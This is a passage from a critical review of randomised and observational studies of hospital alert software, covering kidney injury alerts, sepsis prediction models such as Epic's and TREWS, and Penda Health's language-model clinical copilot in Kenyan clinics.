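Two of the six hospitals, with 765 patients, were non-teaching hospitals, which do not train junior doctors. There, 59 of 379 patients in the alert group (15.6%) died within 14 days, compared with 33 of 386 (8.6%) in the usual-care group (relative risk 1.82, 95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72). At the usual-care rate, about 32 patients in the alert group would have died, about 27 fewer than did.

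There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals, but they decided to divide them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data. If the six hospitals and four outcomes count as 24 separate comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one P value as low as the 0.003 they found up to about 7% of the time, and more often allowing for the different ways of grouping hospitals. Some of the gap also came from differences between the patients, because adjusting for age, illness and other factors reduced the relative risk to 1.58 (1.08 to 2.31). At the four teaching hospitals, the death rate was slightly lower with alerts (7.9% compared with 9.0%), a difference that could be due to chance. Across all six hospitals, it was 8.9% in both groups.

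The researchers also could not explain the deaths by extra fluids, drugs, specialist consultations, the type of clinician who saw the alert, or the number of other alerts. It would be surprising if an alert that changed care so little had nearly doubled mortality.

The death rate after kidney injury at the two hospitals was 8.6% in the two years before the trial, the same as in the usual-care group, so an unusually healthy comparison group does not explain the gap. In the 2015 trial, deaths within 14 days were also slightly more common with alerts (7.7%) than without (7.1%), although a difference that small is well within chance. Wilson and colleagues suggest that alerts could distract clinicians from more important problems, or lead them to act unnecessarily for fear of legal consequences if they do nothing. Larger teaching hospitals might also have safeguards, such as checks on drug doses,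 that catch the resulting mistakes.

Wilson and colleagues call the analysis hypothesis-generating, but they also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect". The first description fits the data better. Chance probably explains much of the gap, but the trial does not show that the alerts were safe at those hospitals. The ethics boards had let the researchers enrol patients without consent because they judged, on little evidence, that an informational alert could hardly hurt anyone.

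A second trial at the same hospitals could have settled whether the finding holds. The researchers proposed including the two non-teaching hospitals in their next study, with a separate safety check halfway through, but the ethics board refused, so the finding remains neither confirmed nor refuted.

### Alerts that name a drug

The next study addressed a weakness of the pop-up, which told clinicians that a patient had a kidney injury but not what to do about it. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) enrolled 5,060 patients at the four teaching hospitals between August 2020 and November 2021. All had a kidney injury and an active order for at least one of three types of drug: anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, ramipril and similar blood pressure drugs, and proton pump inhibitors, which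 reduce stomach acid. When a clinician opened the order screen, the alert showed the creatinine trend, listed the patient's drugs of these types and offered a link to stop them.

Clinicians stopped at least one of the drugs within 24 hours for 61.1% of patients in the alert group and 55.9% in the usual-care group. The effect was greatest for the blood pressure drugs (71% compared with 62%). It was small for the painkillers (82% compared with 79%), because most clinicians were already stopping them without an alert. Progression, dialysis or death within 14 days occurred in 23.1% of the alert group and 25.3% of the usual-care group (relative risk 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.01). This difference could be due to chance, but the interval is also consistent with a relative reduction of up to 17%, so this trial is less discouraging than the previous one.

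Patients taking proton pump inhibitors seemed to benefit from the alert. Among them, 27% in the alert group had a bad outcome, compared with 31% in the usual-care group (relative risk 0.88, 0.79 to 0.98). The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, but it is doubtful that stopping the drug explains the difference. The alert led clinicians to stop the drug for only about five more patients in every 100, yet there were about four fewer bad outcomes per 100, so stopping it would have had to prevent a bad outcome in about four of those five patients. The researchers attributed only about 11% of the benefit to stopping the drug, with wide uncertainty. The alert may have prompted other good care in this sicker group, or the result may be due to chance.

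The result was clearer for the blood pressure drugs. Clinicians stopped them considerably more often, but patients did no better. The trial also found no sign that stopping them caused harm, such as higher blood pressure. Experts disagree about whether stopping these drugs helps, because the drugs lower the pressure that drives filtration but may also improve blood flow within the kidney. An agent that proposed stopping ramipril in every patient with a kidney injury could persuade many doctors to stop it without helping their patients.

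### Advice from specialists within an hour

The Yale group then tested a "kidney action team" in place of the automatic message. *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Aklilu, Menez and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, which enrolled 4,003 patients at seven hospitals in two US health systems between October 2021 and February 2024. After software detected the injury, a doctor and a pharmacist on the team reviewed the patient's case and sent tailored recommendations through the EHR. The median time from detection to recommendation was 56 minutes (Healio, *Kidney care recommendations not alerts increased best practices for hospitalized adults*, 2024).

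Within 24 hours, clinicians who received the recommendations had carried out 33.8% of them, compared with 24.3% in the usual-care group, whose clinicians had not received them. Even so, the kidney injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 19.8% of patients whose clinicians received the advice and 18.4% of those in usual care. The slightly higher rate with the advice could easily be due to chance.

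This trial is especially relevant to language-model agents because the team did by hand what such an agent would try to do, reading the chart after an abnormal result and writing advice for that patient. An agent would have to be remarkably good to give better kidney advice than specialists. If it only matched them, and clinicians responded in the same way, it would change whether about one recommendation in ten was carried out.

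*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, published the same year, reports a trial of 2,208 adults in Nanjing, China. The trial combined an alert with a care bundle, a short list of steps that clinicians should take together. Here too, care changed but outcomes did not.

### Why good advice made so little difference

A correct flag helps a patient only if someone takes an action they would not otherwise have taken, and only if that action works. A rough formula for the benefit is:

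Benefit per flag = PPV × a × b

Here PPV is the share of flags that are correct, a is how much the flag increases the share of patients who get the right action, and b is how much that action reduces the risk of a bad outcome. More accurate software improves only the PPV, which is already close to 100% for the creatinine rule.

In the kidney action team trial, a was about 0.095, the difference between 33.8% and 24.3%. If following all the advice cut bad outcomes by 30%, a large effect, the risk would fall from 18.4% to about 12.9%, and b would be about 0.055. The benefit would then be about 0.005 per alert, or one patient helped for every 190 or so alerts. Detecting an effect that small would take more than 80,000 patients in each group, and the trial had about 2,000. The calculation is crude because it treats every recommendation as equally useful, but it shows that the trial could not have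 detected the benefit of even a very good treatment when so few clinicians changed what they did.

The BigpAK-2 trial (Zarbock and colleagues, Lancet, 2025; summarised by Churpek and colleagues) shows what can happen when uptake is higher. The researchers assigned 1,180 patients recovering from surgery to KDIGO's care bundle or usual care. All had a raised urine marker that indicated a risk of kidney injury. The bundle includes avoiding drugs that harm the kidneys and monitoring the circulation more closely. The table compares the results with those of the Yale trials.

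| Trial | Care with the intervention and with usual care | Bad outcomes with the intervention and with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, 2021 | Intravenous fluid drip ordered: 38.4% and 34.8% | 21.3% and 20.9% |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2023 | A listed drug stopped: 61.1% and 55.9% | 23.1% and 25.3% |
| Aklilu and colleagues, 2024 | Recommendations carried out: 33.8% and 24.3% | 19.8% and 18.4% |
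| Zarbock and colleagues, 2025 | Bundle followed: 47% and 5% | 14.4% and 22.3% |

The bad outcome in the last row is stage 2 or 3 kidney injury, while the other rows combine worsening injury, dialysis and death, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The trial in the last row also enrolled different patients, selecting them with a urine test rather than creatinine. Still, the trial with by far the largest change in care is the only one of the four with a clear benefit.

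ReachMD, a medical news site, reports a 2026 study of 258 critically ill patients with stage 2 or 3 kidney injury at five European centres. Under usual care, only 31% received all the recommended kidney-protecting steps, even though intensive care units have more staff per patient than ordinary wards.

Timing is another possible reason. Creatinine rises only after the kidneys have begun to filter less, so an alert sent within minutes of the result may still come a day or more after the injury. In *10 tips on how to use dynamic risk assessment and alerts*, Quickfall, La and Koyner (2024) argue that care should shift from supporting patients with an established injury to identifying those at risk before the injury worsens.

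Churpek and colleagues tested a version of this idea at the University of Chicago. They used a machine-learning risk score, based on laboratory results and vital signs, to find patients at risk of kidney injury whose creatinine had not yet met the KDIGO definition. Between 2019 and 2024, with a long pause during the pandemic, they randomly assigned 180 of these patients to early consultation or usual care. In the early consultation group, a kidney specialist saw the patient and spoke to the treating team, usually on the same day. The mean peak change in creatinine over seven days did not differ meaningfully between the groups (0.05 mg/dL with early consultation and −0.03 mg/dL with usual care). Kidney injury developed in 42% of patients with early consultation and 36% with usual care.

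The risk score worked about as well as its developers had predicted, but only 16% of the patients it flagged went on to a stage 2 or 3 injury. Predicting an injury has a lower PPV than detecting one that has already happened, so earlier warnings flag more patients who would have been fine without them. The trial's 180 patients were enough to detect a 62% reduction in stage 2 injuries but not a smaller one, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

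Clinicians also followed the early advice less often. For drugs, fluids and blood pressure support, they fully carried out 41% of the recommendations from the early consultations, compared with 68% in the usual-care group, where the treating team had asked for the specialists. The 68% is based on only 22 recommendations for a few patients, who by then had an injury or another clear problem. Still, it is plausible that doctors take advice more seriously when they have asked for it, and a background agent gives advice that nobody asked for.

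Another explanation is that there is little effective treatment to prompt. No drug reverses an established kidney injury, so care consists mainly of correcting fluids and blood pressure, removing harmful drugs and treating the cause. These steps help some patients more than others. According to a Rethinking Clinical Trials summary of a talk on the Yale trials, the results led the team to see acute kidney injury as a condition with many causes, for which a single message was unlikely to work. The creatinine rule flags a dehydrated patient, who needs fluid, in the same way as a patient with heart failure, whom the same fluid could harm.

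The outcome measure may also have hidden some benefit. In the 2021 trial, about three-quarters of the usual-care patients who had a bad outcome were counted because their injury had progressed, which mostly meant a further rise in creatinine. Such a rise is a poor guide to how a patient feels or how well the kidneys will work a year later. But the measure is unlikely to explain the results by itself. Extra fluids dilute creatinine, and stopping drugs like ramipril can lower it by raising the filtration pressure, so alerts that prompted these changes might look better on this measure than they really were. Deaths did not fall significantly either.

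Low uptake seems the best-supported explanation, because researchers measured it directly and found it low in every trial. It cannot be the full explanation, since clinicians did stop the blood pressure drugs more often and nothing improved. Hospitals that want better results from alerts would need to choose an action that works and make sure clinicians carry it out.

### The case for alerts

The case for alerts rests largely on programmes that include more than an alert. The UK's National Health Service detects kidney injury automatically as part of routine care, and the closest thing to a randomised test of the approach there is a trial that Selby and colleagues published in 2019. It tested a programme that combined alerts with a care bundle and staff education. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital starts with usual care and the hospitals switch to the new programme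 one after another, so researchers can compare each hospital with its own past and with hospitals that have not yet switched.

The trial covered 24,059 episodes of kidney injury. Patients spent less time in hospital under the programme, but their risk of death did not change. Staff completed the care bundle in 40.2% of cases. The trial's design makes it impossible to tell whether the alert, the bundle or the education shortened stays. The results could also mislead if the programme led clinicians to test more often and find more mild cases, because the average patient would then look healthier even if care had not changed.

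That problem is greater in studies that compare periods before and after an alert. The Nanjing researchers counted 10 earlier non-randomised studies, 7 of which reported better patient outcomes, while the randomised trials were less favourable. One before-and-after study of 64,512 patients with kidney injury found that deaths fell from 10.2% to 9.4% after a hospital system introduced decision support. Deaths among patients without kidney injury did not change over the same period, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* also found that deaths fell after the change at a South American teaching hospital, but the researchers note that more patients had stayed at stage 1, which may have contributed.

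*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with a lower risk of death, but they were associated with a lower risk of progression and less use of anti-inflammatory painkillers after the injury. Patients in the alert groups were also more likely to see a kidney specialist and to receive dialysis. Specialists may have started dialysis sooner in patients who needed it, or some patients may have received an invasive treatment they could have avoided. The mortality result does not support the more favourable explanation.

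Narrower alerts may do better. Both Yale alert studies cite NINJA, a programme in which children's hospitals targeted drugs that damage the kidneys and reported fewer injuries. It was a quality-improvement project, not a randomised trial, but the alert led to a specific action, and clinicians could often change the drugs or monitor them more closely.

Alerts may also have benefits that short trials cannot detect. In *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Patients*, a cluster-randomised trial of 200 people with heart disease, an alert and care bundle made no difference to kidney function. But the discharge letters of 40% of patients in the intervention group mentioned the kidney injury, compared with 25% in the comparison group. A general practitioner who knows about a recent kidney injury can repeat the creatinine test and avoid prescribing ibuprofen. The 2021 and 2023 trials counted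 their main outcomes over only 14 days, which is too short to show whether this follow-up prevents chronic kidney disease.

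## Sepsis alerts

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It is responsible for a third of hospital deaths in the US, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Clinicians treat it with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. An early alert could therefore do more good for sepsis than for kidney injury, which has little effective treatment.

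Sepsis is also much harder to detect. No single blood test defines it, and its early signs, such as a fast heartbeat, confusion and low blood pressure, also occur in dehydration and heart failure. The creatinine rule is correct almost by definition, but sepsis software has to estimate a probability, and most of its alerts are false.

### How repeated scores become an alert

Epic Systems makes an EHR that serves 54% of patients in the United States. The first version of its Epic Sepsis Model came out in 2018. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input, such as heart rate or a blood result, by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It then converts the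 total, z, into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

The software repeats the calculation every 15 minutes with the latest data and shows a score from 0 to 100. Take a fictional woman recovering from bowel surgery, and suppose her total is −3.5 at 8 am, which gives a score of about 3. At 11:30 a nurse records a faster heartbeat, which adds 0.5 and raises the score to about 5. At 12:15 the laboratory reports a high white cell count, which adds 0.6 and brings the score to about 8. If the hospital has set the threshold at 6, the software sends an alert at 12:15. (These weights are invented.)

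A lower threshold catches more cases and produces more false alerts. Repeated scoring adds to the false alerts, because a patient scored every 15 minutes gets 96 scores a day, and any one that crosses the threshold triggers an alert. Many hospitals therefore silence further alerts about the same patient for some hours after the first.

### The first version at Michigan

External validation means testing a model on patients other than those its developers used. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model this way in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%).

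Epic's sepsis prediction model had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.63 among Michigan Medicine patients, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

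With the threshold at 6, the software flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Only 843 of the flagged stays (about 12%) involved sepsis, so clinicians would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they reassessed a patient at every high score and counted only sepsis that began within the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations to find each case, according to Healthcare Innovation.

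Of the 843 patients the software flagged correctly, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. On these figures, about one flag in 38 was for a patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

According to Fierce Healthcare, Epic replied that Michigan had skipped the tuning that should come before use and had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. Epic said a higher threshold would have been better for ward doctors and nurses. It also denied that the model was secret, saying that customers' administrators can see its formula and inputs.

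The argument about the threshold is weak because a higher threshold, while reducing false alerts, would miss even more than the 67% of cases already missed. It also would not change the AUROC, which measures the ranking across all thresholds. The argument about tuning is stronger, because refitting the weights to local patients can improve the ranking.

In a statement quoted by TechTarget, Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That is a fair reading of the same number, but a retrospective study cannot show whether clinicians would have noticed those alerts among the other 6,788. Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's definition relied only on billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

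Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites validations of the first version with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. According to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, one likely reason is that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, the hospitals that might most want help.

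### Scores that follow clinicians' suspicions

A model can also seem accurate because its inputs include signs that clinicians already suspect sepsis. Suppose a doctor examines the woman recovering from surgery at 11:40, suspects an infection, and orders antibiotics and a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood). The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so her score would rise above 6 at 11:45. If she met the formal definition of sepsis at 3 pm, a study would count the alert as a warning more than three hours early, even though the doctor was already treating her. Researchers call this leakage because the inputs contain information about the answer.

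According to the University of Michigan, a second Michigan team tested for this in a study published in NEJM AI. The study covered 77,000 hospitalised adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The researchers calculated the AUROC three times, each time using only the scores up to an earlier point.

| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
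| Before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The 0.62 is close to the 0.63 from 2021. The 0.53 means that before clinicians began to investigate, the scores barely separated patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. The researchers "suspect" that some inputs encode clinicians' suspicion. Part of the fall may instead be because patients in the early hours of an infection do not differ much from everyone else. Either way, clinicians would have learned little new from the alerts. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* reports a separate study, on data from 2019 and 2020, in which the model also tended to flag sepsis long after clinicians had acted.

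Clinicians' decisions also affect which patients are counted as having sepsis. Researchers usually identify cases with the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require worsening organ function and a suspected infection. In records, "suspected infection" means that someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated therefore doesn't meet the criteria, and an alert about her counts as false. But if an alert persuades a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient with a borderline illness, the patient may then meet the criteria, and the alert will count as correct.

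### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of one weighted sum, and each hospital trains it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, just after each had switched to it. For a fair comparison, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases.

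| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians showed suspicion | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to evaluate per case within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

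This is a clear improvement. On the same patients, the first version had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of its flags were correct. Leakage also seems much smaller. For the second row, the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (which can show that tissues are short of oxygen), and the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. When the software correctly flagged a case, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

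Even so, most alerts were false. Sepsis occurred in only 2% to 7% of encounters at these sites, so even a specificity of 83% to 96% left three to seven false alerts for every true one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but could not make the remaining ones more accurate.

The 60% is also inflated because it leaves out some sepsis cases. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the excluded patients are counted as misses, the software caught about 42% of cases at Michigan and about 54% at Emory, which had the fewest exclusions. Many of the excluded patients may have been obviously ill on arrival, but the model could not have helped the others.

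The thresholds varied so much that a hospital could not safely copy another's setting. A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three. The model did best where more sepsis began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues (2026) suggest that infections acquired outside hospital are easier to detect than those that develop in patients already ill with something else.

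The study's alerts were live, so they could have influenced who received cultures and antibiotics, and therefore who counted as septic. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for care. The study also did not measure whether patients did better.

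By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. At a June 2026 roundtable published by CAP TODAY (2026), a magazine for pathologists, Nkem Okoye, a laboratory leader at Northwell Health in New York, said her organisation had tried Epic's sepsis model and found more false alarms than it expected. Northwell plans to pilot its own model, which predicts deterioration from any cause, and compare it with Epic's. Okoye gave no numbers and did not say which version Northwell had tried, but her complaint is consistent with the 2026 results.

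### Quick answers and lower mortality

Most of the evidence that sepsis software saves lives comes from other systems. One is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Suchi Saria and colleagues developed at Johns Hopkins University. Adams and colleagues studied it at five hospitals and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. According to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024), the study found lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter hospital stays when a clinician confirmed the alert.

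Every hospital in that comparison used TREWS. The study compared patients whose alerts clinicians answered promptly with patients whose alerts they answered late or not at all. Clinicians decided which alerts to answer quickly, so the two groups could have differed in ways that affect survival (confounding).

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose TREWS flags 1,000 patients with sepsis. In 700 the illness is typical, and 10% of them die. The other 300 have several illnesses that make sepsis harder to recognize, and 25% of them die. Suppose also that answering an alert does not affect survival, but that clinicians answer quickly for 80% of the typical patients and 40% of the others.

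| | Typical patients | Complicated patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer | 560 | 120 | 86 | 12.6% |
| Slow or no answer | 140 | 180 | 59 | 18.4% |

Mortality can look about 31% lower when clinicians answer an alert quickly, even if answering has no effect. Researchers can adjust for recorded illnesses and severity, as Adams and colleagues did. They can't fully adjust for what a nurse noticed at the bedside, or for short-staffed shifts when alerts go unanswered and other care is late too. Patients who die soon after the alert, before anyone has time to answer, also distort the comparison because their deaths count against slow responses.

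Confounding could also make the software look less useful than it is, if clinicians respond fastest to alerts for the sickest patients. The study supports the view that prompt attention to alerts is associated with better survival, but it can't show how many patients would have died without TREWS. Estimating that would require comparing similar wards or hospitals with and without the software, preferably assigned at random.

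The study is better evidence that clinicians will use such a system. Over two years at five hospitals, a doctor or other senior clinician evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. The commentary gives much of the credit to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design TREWS, though it says the two systems differ in many other ways. Scientific American reports that Saria founded Bayesian Health, the company that developed TREWS further, so she has a financial interest in the system.

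### Two emergency departments in San Diego

COMPOSER is a deep-learning model that predicts sepsis from blood results, vital signs, age, illnesses and drugs. Its developers at the University of California San Diego wanted to reduce false alarms. When a patient's data differ too much from its training data, the model labels the case "indeterminate" instead of giving a score (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*).

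In two emergency departments, Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before COMPOSER went live with 1,152 from the 145 days after. Alerts went to nurses, who open charts often and could decide whether to tell a doctor. Each nurse received about 1.65 alerts a month. Nurses closed 5.9% of alerts without responding, and in more than half of cases they chose to notify a doctor immediately.

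Mortality among patients with sepsis was 10.3% before COMPOSER was introduced and 9.5% after. This fall of 0.8 percentage points amounts to about nine deaths and could easily be chance. The researchers reported a larger fall of 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives saved, because they compared the 9.5% with a forecast. Their statistical model used earlier trends, the season and patients' characteristics to predict that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER. A forecast is reasonable when the later period covers mostly winter months, but the result is then only as reliable as the forecasting model.

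The study had no comparison hospital without COMPOSER over the same months. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites. The number of patients with sepsis also rose from about 7.2 a day to 7.9, perhaps because of the winter or because alerts led staff to find more mild cases, as could also have happened in the British kidney programme. But a standard measure of organ damage at diagnosis was the same in both periods.

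Boussina and colleagues suggest that faster antibiotics explain the fall in deaths. For an 80-year-old man whose other characteristics were typical, their analysis predicts antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse notified a doctor, compared with 14.5 hours if the nurse reported no suspected infection. This comparison may be confounded in the same way as the TREWS study, because nurses notify doctors about patients who look infected, and those patients would probably get antibiotics sooner anyway. The share of patients who received all the recommended early treatments is better evidence. It was 53.4%, compared with a forecast of 48.4%. The study did not measure harm to patients who had an alert but no sepsis, such as needless antibiotics.

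The San Diego group has since added a language model to COMPOSER. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a version that relies on COMPOSER's score for most cases and uses the language model only when the score falls in an uncertain middle range. The language model assesses 19 possible diagnoses, including conditions that resemble sepsis, such as heart failure and a blood clot in the lung.

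### A randomised trial in Saudi Arabia

The study with the strongest design, SCREEN (Arabi and colleagues, JAMA), tested the simplest software, a rule that uses no laboratory results. The rule alerted the nurse and doctor when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The trial randomised 45 wards at five hospitals to different start dates between October 2019 and July 2021, a stepped-wedge design like that of the British kidney programme. Before a ward's start date, the software ran there without alerting staff.

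The final analysis covered 60,055 patients. Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, reports that 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) in the screening group died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) without screening. But after statistical adjustment, it reports a 15% lower risk of death with screening (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

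The adjustment matters so much because every ward moved from no screening to screening, so screened patients were admitted later on average. The trial ran through the COVID-19 pandemic, and 11.8% of screened patients had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. Suppose 3% of a ward's patients would die in an ordinary month and 4% during a pandemic wave. If the ward started screening just before the wave, and screening prevented 15% of deaths, 3.4% of its patients would die instead of 4%. A simple comparison would show a rise from 3% to 3.4%, even though screening had helped.

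The analysis therefore has to adjust for time, and wards still without the alert provide a comparison for most of the trial. But by the last period every ward had the alert, and pandemic waves may have hit some wards much harder than others. The researchers also excluded data from wards that became intensive care units. Deaths did not differ before adjustment, so the whole estimated benefit depends on how well the statistical model handled these changes.

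The size of the effect is also hard to explain from the changes in care. The reported benefit, one death prevented for every 206 patients screened, would mean about 143 fewer deaths. Compared with the rates in the other group, about 325 more of the 4,299 screened patients who triggered an alert received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, and about 370 more received new antibiotics during their stay. The alert would have had to prevent one death for every two or three extra patients treated, which seems too many. These counts are unadjusted and omit any earlier treatment or closer observation that alerts may have prompted. Still, the true benefit is probably smaller than 15%.

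Critical Care Reviews also lists possible harms. Screened patients had higher adjusted odds of a cardiac arrest call (odds ratio 1.24), of starting dialysis or similar treatment (1.20) and of *Clostridioides difficile* gut infection (1.30), but they were less likely to need drugs to support their blood pressure or to acquire drug-resistant bacteria. Giving more antibiotics could plausibly have caused the extra gut infections, while the rise in dialysis is harder to explain. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality*, a critique by a physician, objects that the published article did not discuss the tiny absolute difference or make clear in its conclusion that it counted only deaths in hospital.

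SCREEN remains better evidence than the TREWS and COMPOSER studies because its wards started screening at randomly assigned times. Its alerts also changed clinicians' behaviour more than most of the kidney alerts did. Nurses and doctors each acknowledged more than 70% of alerts, and 14.4% of flagged patients received fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% without screening. The alert came with training and a set procedure for assessing the patient, so the results reflect the whole programme rather than the alert alone.

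Smaller randomised trials also suggest that alerts improve care, but they offer less evidence on survival. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand in which 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without. The review found three studies of such alerts in use, with significant benefits for patients in two. Those two were presumably TREWS and COMPOSER, which would mean that the only randomised study of the three had no proven benefit for patients.

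Boussina and colleagues cite a small, single-centre randomised trial of Epic's first model, in which patients in the alert group spent more days alive and out of hospital over 28 days. If that result holds up, a model with poor discrimination can still help when staff respond well to it. It is also unclear who should receive the alert. San Diego sent it to nurses, while the Saudi hospitals sent it to nurses and doctors. Columbia University's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*, a completed trial, compared sending alerts to nurses, to prescribing clinicians and to both.

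## AI Consult, a background checker in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult uses a language model to check a whole clinic visit, whatever the patient's complaint, while each kidney or sepsis alert checks for one condition. Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built it into its EHR. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship, and who diagnose and prescribe without a doctor.

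AI Consult runs when a clinician finishes typing in certain fields of the record, including one for tests, rather than when a laboratory feed delivers a result. The model reads any results along with the rest of the notes, but a result that came back after the clinician had finished with the patient would not start a check.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whom an officer diagnosed with bacterial tonsillitis, and whose blood count also showed low haemoglobin (9.9 g/dL) and unusually small red cells. AI Consult flagged that the diagnosis left out the anaemia, and suggested looking for the cause and considering iron tests. The officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses. The published record lists no iron test, so the officer seems to have written down the most common cause without confirming it.

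In both main studies the tool ran on GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model that much stronger ones have since replaced, so its error rates are probably higher than a current model's would be. The findings about how clinicians respond to its advice will likely stay relevant longer.

### From a button to automatic checks

Penda first tried simpler software, adding decision trees in 2019 and 2020 that reminded clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, though Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time. The reminders covered only a small part of what the clinicians treat.

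In February 2024 Penda added a button that sent the notes to a language model. The officer chose a type of feedback, such as a short summary or a full management plan, and read the reply in a text box. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that officers used the button in 4% of visits at first and 47% eight months later.

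The researchers also collected the views of 42 staff. Most valued the advice, but some officers used it only for complex or unclear cases and skipped it when they felt confident. Staff also complained that the model recommended drugs not sold in Kenya and tests that their clinics rarely did. The model once mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

A tool that clinicians open with a button helps only those who suspect they need help. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, so she would have had no reason to press a button. The later, automatic version of the tool displayed a yellow message telling her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. One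 case doesn't show how often this happens, but it explains why Penda made the checks automatic in January 2025.

### Choosing the moment to interrupt

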